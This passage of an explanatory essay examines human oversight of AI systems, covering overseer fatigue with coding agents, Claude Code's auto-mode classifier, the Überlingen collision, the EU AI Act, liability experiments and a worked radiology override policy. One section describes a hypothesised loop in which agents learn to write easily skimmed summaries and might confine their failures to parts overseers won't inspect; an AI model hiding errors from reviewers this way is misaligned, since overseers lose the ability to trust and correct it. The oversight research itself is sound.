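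Overseers get plenty of practice, but mostly at approving harmless actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, someone who reviews 100 a day will see a dangerous one about twice in a working year. That is too few to learn from, and after a long run of harmless actions, the overseer learns to expect the next one to be harmless too.

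How soon overseers learn of a mistake depends on what went wrong. If an agent breaks a program, a test may fail within minutes, but months may pass before anyone notices that it leaked a password or introduced a security weakness. By then, the overseer may not remember approving that step. Overseers will therefore believe that many of their harmful approvals were correct.

Overseers may never learn that an action they stopped was harmless, just as bail judges never learn how the people they detain would have behaved. But a software team can run a refused command on an isolated copy of the system. By testing a sample of refused and approved commands, the team could estimate how often its overseers stop harmless actions and approve harmful ones. This works less well for actions whose effects depend on other people, such as sending a message to a customer.

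### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about skill loss to AI agents, and conclude that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. As overseers lose skill and understand less of what the system is doing, they rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as evidence that an agent did well and use it in training. If tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may lead agents to write more of them, making errors harder for the next overseer to notice. An agent that could predict which parts of its work people won't inspect might also confine its failures to those parts.

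The evidence for this argument comes largely from other kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on over-reliance, developers' accounts of losing focus, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The colonoscopy studies conflict on whether experienced people lose skills. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment involved people approving an agent's actions, but it happened within a session, which suggests fatigue or habit rather than lost skill. The predicted feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated it from start to finish.

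Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Have overseers record their own view first; require explicit verification before consequential steps |
| Decision design | Limit what the agent may do without approval; present related changes for review together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Plant known errors; check whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same |
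| Training and exercises | Have people regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforce breaks; rotate people between tasks |
| Role design | Choose overseers who know the task and do not benefit from approving the output |

Planting errors is especially useful because it measures how often a particular overseer catches them. An organisation could give overseers who miss errors a break or retraining. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of overseeing well.

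Asking users to make fewer, larger decisions may also help, since they scrutinise plans more than individual commands, although they may miss one bad action among many good ones in a large batch. Having users record their own view first looks less promising, because people in the heart-sound experiment often abandoned correct first judgements. Some users may resist remedies that slow them down. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

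Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is some evidence that people do adapt, but the testers' low catch rate suggests that ordinary use of these tools has not made people good at spotting danger.

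Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that both are necessary, but argue that people need attention and skill to use them, and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session. The last objection is that AI will become reliable enough to need no oversight. They respond that nobody has shown this, and that training on approvals from inattentive users could make agents worse. The AISI incident supports their caution, though it happened under unusually permissive conditions.

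Anthropic's results suggest that software may do most of the checking better than people, whereas Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks only as a supplement to human review. In auto mode, the classifier replaces most human approvals, although Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. The user then has to judge an agent that has repeatedly attempted things the classifier flagged as risky, after a long period with little practice at judging its actions.

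## How to design authority to override

An organisation that uses AI should decide before an emergency who may overrule the system, in which direction and on what grounds. Aviation and medicine have settled this in opposite ways. When two airliners are about to collide, pilots must follow an automatic system even if an air traffic controller tells them otherwise, while doctors may set aside almost any recommendation from software.

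### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their systems coordinate so one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend. TCAS raises the same problem of when to override a recommendation, though, like Petrov's warning system, it is not AI in the modern sense.

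On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working at two screens, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. He noticed the danger late and told the passenger jet to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the passenger jet to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The passenger jet's crew obeyed the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions and repeated his order. Both aircraft descended and collided 43 seconds after his first order, killing all 71 people on board.

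German investigators blamed the controller's late reaction and the crew's decision to keep descending despite a TCAS instruction to climb. They also found the rules and manuals on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. In November 2003 the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization told pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even when it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A stall warning, for example, still takes priority.

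The rule suits decisions that people must make in seconds, with less recent information than the machine has. It also suits systems in which one person's override can make it dangerous for someone else to comply. The cargo crew followed their TCAS instruction, which was safe only if the other crew followed theirs.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove a general version of this. If an algorithm chooses each step of a plan assuming that people will follow all of them, even rare departures can make the results far worse than either the full plan or existing practice. Suppose a treatment helps 80% of patients. An AI recommends stopping it and starting a new drug a week later, a plan that would help 95%. Only 40% do well if they stop the old treatment and never start the new drug. If doctors follow each recommendation 70% of the time, about 79% of patients do well, fewer than without the AI. If doctors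 had to accept or reject the plan as a whole, and accepted it 70% of the time, 90.5% would do well.

The right amount of authority depends more on the decision than on the profession. Doctors usually have longer to decide than someone trying to avoid a collision, they may know something the AI lacks, and the patient also has a say. But some medical devices restrict the user. A public defibrillator won't deliver a shock unless it detects a heart rhythm that a shock can treat, even if a bystander feels sure the patient needs one. With most models, the bystander can still decline to press the button.

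### What European law requires

According to the European Commission, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and the provider can build them in or specify them for the organisation that will use the system. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, spot malfunctions and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to override an output, stop the system or decide not to use it in a particular situation. The Commission's *Article 26* page adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

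The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes AI used in employment, credit and law enforcement, and the second includes medical devices. Much diagnostic software will therefore have until August 2028 to comply.

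Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether their overrides are right. Its provision on automation bias is also weak because it relies on making people aware of the bias, which only partly protected Skitka's students. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects how design and context cause the bias. It also argues that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. Even if an inspector finds a warning in the manual, they can't confirm that employees remember it when tired.

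Overseers may also lack basic facts about the system. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for companies that build hiring software. They warn that a company building on another firm's general-purpose model may be unable to get the technical information it needs, which makes it harder for employers to oversee the finished product. An employer can partly fill that gap by testing the system on its own past cases.

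### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. The policies he surveyed include the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. He finds that such policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although most research suggests they can't reliably do this.

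He adds that the rules make flawed algorithms look acceptable. Suppose a welfare agency wants a tool that often wrongly accuses claimants of fraud. The agency might struggle to defend the tool as an automatic system, but can adopt it if a caseworker signs off on each accusation. If the caseworker seldom spots the false ones, claimants are little safer. When an accusation proves false, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker.

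Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would then have to publish the justification and win approval through a democratic review before using the algorithm. It should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, no matter who supervises it.

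One reply is that some overseers catch errors. The child-welfare screeners followed faulty scores less often, and the most experienced radiologists in the mammography study improved on the AI's suggestions. But other groups in similar jobs did not, which supports Green's demand for evidence about each use. A stronger reply is that approval comes too early to catch many failures. An AI can pass a review and perform worse a year later when the patients change, and a committee that meets every few months can't stop an agent that is deleting files. Public reviewers may also lack the expertise to challenge a polished justification.

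These replies are reasons to supplement the review with continuing tests and someone who can stop the system, not to drop it. Green himself rejects both abandoning human oversight and banning governments from using algorithms. His argument is strongest against an organisation that cites its overseers as a safeguard but has never measured which errors they catch.

### Blame and incentives

Operators also consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this with more than 1,300 people acting as jurors in a June 2025 *NEJM AI* study. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent damage. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim report how often participants sided with the patient.

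| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |

In a second case, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had found the cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff. Participants who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI.

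The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case, but the AI changed how much blame the radiologist received. The study covers only one kind of override, dismissing a correct alarm. A radiologist who doubts an alarm has an incentive to order another test however unlikely the alarm is to be right, and Bernstein worries about the expense and anxiety that would result. Ordering a test also protects a radiologist who doubts an "all clear", so fear of a lawsuit may encourage useful overrides of that kind.

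The order of work also matters to jurors. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a similar experiment with 282 participants, in which the AI had correctly flagged a bleed. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Participants may have been rewarding the extra care of a second reading rather than the order. Cognitive forcing did not make people more accurate in the heart-sound experiment, but a written first reading may still protect a doctor in court.

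Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, distinguished disagreeing with the AI from departing from normal practice. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy, then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. In the versions where the doctor rejected the AI's advice, the doctor gave the other dose.

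| AI's advice and doctor's response | 1,202 American adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

A doctor who overrode the AI to give the standard dose seemed about as reasonable as one who followed the AI. Doctors who departed from both the AI and standard care received the lowest ratings. The physicians' answers matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American juries decide for themselves. If real cases go the same way, overriding the AI to return to standard care carries little extra legal risk, and a doctor who departs from both should write down exactly why.

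The American Medical Association wants new laws to protect physicians when AI they used as intended harms a patient. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*, report that it also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors held responsible for harm from AI they require physicians to use, and AI companies required to disclose performance data. Disclosure would give juries the error rates that affected verdicts in Bernstein's study. But legal protection could backfire if it covered only doctors who accepted the AI's answer, because doctors would then have even more reason to suppress a correct objection. It should cover well-documented overrides equally.

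Employers also create incentives. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that the AI Act calls for someone who can override the system while "the systems penalize exactly that person". If operators have to fill in a long form to override but can accept with one click, the extra work is a small penalty for every objection. A target for the number of overrides would be no better, since operators could meet it by rejecting good advice. McClune also cites a report that contractors hired by OpenAI to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Organisations that pay for human review should check that the reviewers are making their own judgements.

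### Advice that leaves the answer open

An AI can withhold its recommendation in some cases. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment, the most successful algorithm took into account when people would follow its advice. Suppose an AI is right in 98% of 700 routine cases and 70% of 300 unusual ones, while an operator working alone is right in 90% of the routine cases and 80% of the unusual ones. The AI alone would get 896 of the 1,000 cases right, and the operator alone would get 870. If the AI advised only on the routine cases, and the operator accepted that advice and decided the rest, they would get 926 right.

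Selective advice works only if the designer knows in advance which cases are unusual and the operator follows the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that earlier work on simpler or more interpretable recommendations assumed people would always follow recommendations they could understand. Selective advice can also cause omission errors if operators assume that no advice means no problem. The display should therefore distinguish "no problem found" from "no advice on this case".

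Another option is to flag a risk and leave the decision to the operator. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) asked 954 people, many of them clinicians, whether to send medical help or the police to men in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their choices did not depend on the men's race or religion. When a deliberately biased model recommended what to do, participants became more likely to send the police to Black and Muslim men. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, their choices remained unbiased. However, the flags prevented harm because people gave them little weight, and people might give equally little weight to a correct flag.

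### Choosing the rules

Authority to override should go to people with a good record on the task. Seniority is a poor substitute, since years of experience did not distinguish the better bail judges. An operator with no record can still have the authority to stop and ask for help, because stopping unnecessarily usually does less harm than other mistaken overrides.

One person should normally be able to stop an action alone, but proceeding against a warning should require a second person's agreement. A nurse who doubts that an infusion pump's new dose is safe should be able to pause the pump alone, provided that a pause is safe for that drug. The nurse should need a colleague's agreement to give a dose the software has flagged as dangerous. The colleague should judge the case without knowing the nurse's view, since adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight task.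 Where stopping is itself dangerous, as with a ventilator, one person should be able to switch to a tested backup alone.

An operator's authority to act alone should also depend on their reason for overriding. A fact the AI lacked can justify replacing its answer at once if the operator can verify the fact and it clearly changes the decision. An unexplained hunch should normally lead to a further check. It justifies replacing the answer only if the operator's hunches have a good enough record, or if there is no time to check and wrongly accepting the AI's answer would be much worse than wrongly rejecting it.

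Operators should be able to enter "hunch" as the reason for an override. If they have to give an explanation, they may invent one. A later reviewer learns almost nothing from a stock phrase such as "flight risk". Operators can choose in seconds between a missing fact, a faulty input, a different reading of the same evidence and a hunch, and the organisation can then compare how often each kind of override is right. Before they learn the outcome, operators should also record how sure they are.

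The time limit for a check should be short enough that the result is still useful, and everyone should know what happens when time runs out. At Überlingen, a rule the crew had practised could have settled how to respond before takeoff.

Operators need to see the results of both the advice they accept and the advice they override. If they saw only their failed overrides, they would learn to accept everything. The organisation can use these results to widen or withdraw operators' authority, but only once it has enough cases to distinguish skill from luck.

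### A policy for reading head scans

Suppose a hospital's ten radiologists use AI to look for bleeding on 20,000 head scans a year. The figures here are invented, but a hospital could estimate its own from old scans with known diagnoses.

| AI's answer | Scans | AI wrong | Wrong answers the radiologist doubts | Right answers the radiologist doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 18,000 | 50 | 30 | 540 |
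| Bleed | 2,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 40 |

If a hospital decides that missing a bleed is 50 times as bad as treating a healthy patient's scan as suspicious, a radiologist should override the AI's "clear" answer when the chance that it is wrong is above 1/51, or about 2%. The radiologist should override a "bleed" answer only when the chance that it is wrong is above 50/51, or about 98%.

When radiologists doubt the AI's "clear" answer, 30 of 570 scans, or about 5%, show a bleed. That is above 2%, so any radiologist may mark a scan as suspicious on a hunch, without permission, and a colleague then reads it. If colleagues find 24 of the 30 bleeds and clear 500 of the 540 healthy scans, only about 1% of the scans they clear have a bleed, and the hospital can safely release those results.

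When radiologists doubt the AI's "bleed" answer, they are right in 900 of 940 cases, or about 96%. That is below the 98% required to dismiss a flagged bleed alone, so a colleague must agree. If colleagues agree to dismiss 810 of the 900 false alarms and 10 of the 40 real bleeds, the AI is wrong in almost 99% of the cases both radiologists reject. Requiring a second reader then prevents 30 missed bleeds a year. At ten minutes each, the second readings in both directions take about 250 hours.

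The second reader sees neither the AI's answer nor the first radiologist's. The hospital mixes undisputed scans into the queue so that the second reader can't assume every scan is disputed. If the second reader hasn't answered within 15 minutes, the scan stays marked as suspicious and a senior radiologist takes over. Some stroke patients need a faster decision. A clot-dissolving drug could be disastrous if they have a bleed, but they can also lose brain tissue if it is delayed. For these patients, the senior stroke doctor decides if no second reader has answered within five minutes.

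For one scan in ten, the radiologist records a reading before the AI's answer appears. This gives them regular practice and shows how often they abandon a correct first judgement. It also creates the kind of record that helped the radiologist in the mock-jury experiment.

Each radiologist sees only about five real cases a year in which the software wrongly answers "clear", too few to show whether they would notice the error. The hospital therefore adds 20 test cases a year to each radiologist's queue, using old scans of known bleeds that the software falsely labels as clear. It tells the radiologist about each test as soon as they sign the report, before the result can affect anyone's care.

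If a radiologist catches 12 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is about 39% to 78%. If the department catches 120 of 200, the interval is 53% to 67%. One year of tests can therefore show whether the department needs better safeguards, but it is seldom enough to judge one person. The tests also raise the share of wrong "clear" answers from about 0.3% to 1.4%, which may keep radiologists more alert while the tests continue.

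The audit has to cover accepted answers, because 20 of the AI's missed bleeds are among the 17,430 "clear" answers that nobody doubted. A random sample of 500 would probably contain none of them, so the hospital instead searches its records for patients who later returned with a bleed, and rereads the scans the AI was least certain about. Accepted "bleed" answers are easier to audit because about 100 of the 1,060 are false alarms, so a random sample of 200 should include about 19.

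The hospital also counts disagreements, which average 29 a week. If there are more than 45 in a week, it runs the AI on stored scans with known diagnoses to check whether it has deteriorated. Any radiologist may switch the AI off at once, and the hospital keeps enough staff to read scans without it. Switching it back on requires a successful test and the head of department's approval.

A radiologist can earn the right to dismiss flagged bleeds on their own by showing that fewer than 2% of their proposed dismissals would miss a real bleed. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 150 checked dismissals in a row without a missed bleed, or at least 19 months at 94 proposed dismissals a year. The average radiologist here would almost never pass, because about 4% of their dismissals are wrong.

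This authority expires whenever the hospital installs a new version of the AI. Suppose an upgrade cuts false alarms from 1,000 to 250 while the AI finds as many bleeds as before. If radiologists still doubt the same proportions of right and wrong answers, the AI will be wrong in only 85% of the "bleed" answers they doubt. When a second radiologist shares the doubt, the figure will rise to about 95%, which is still below the 98% threshold. Two radiologists will therefore no longer be enough to dismiss the warning, and the patient will need another scan or a different test.
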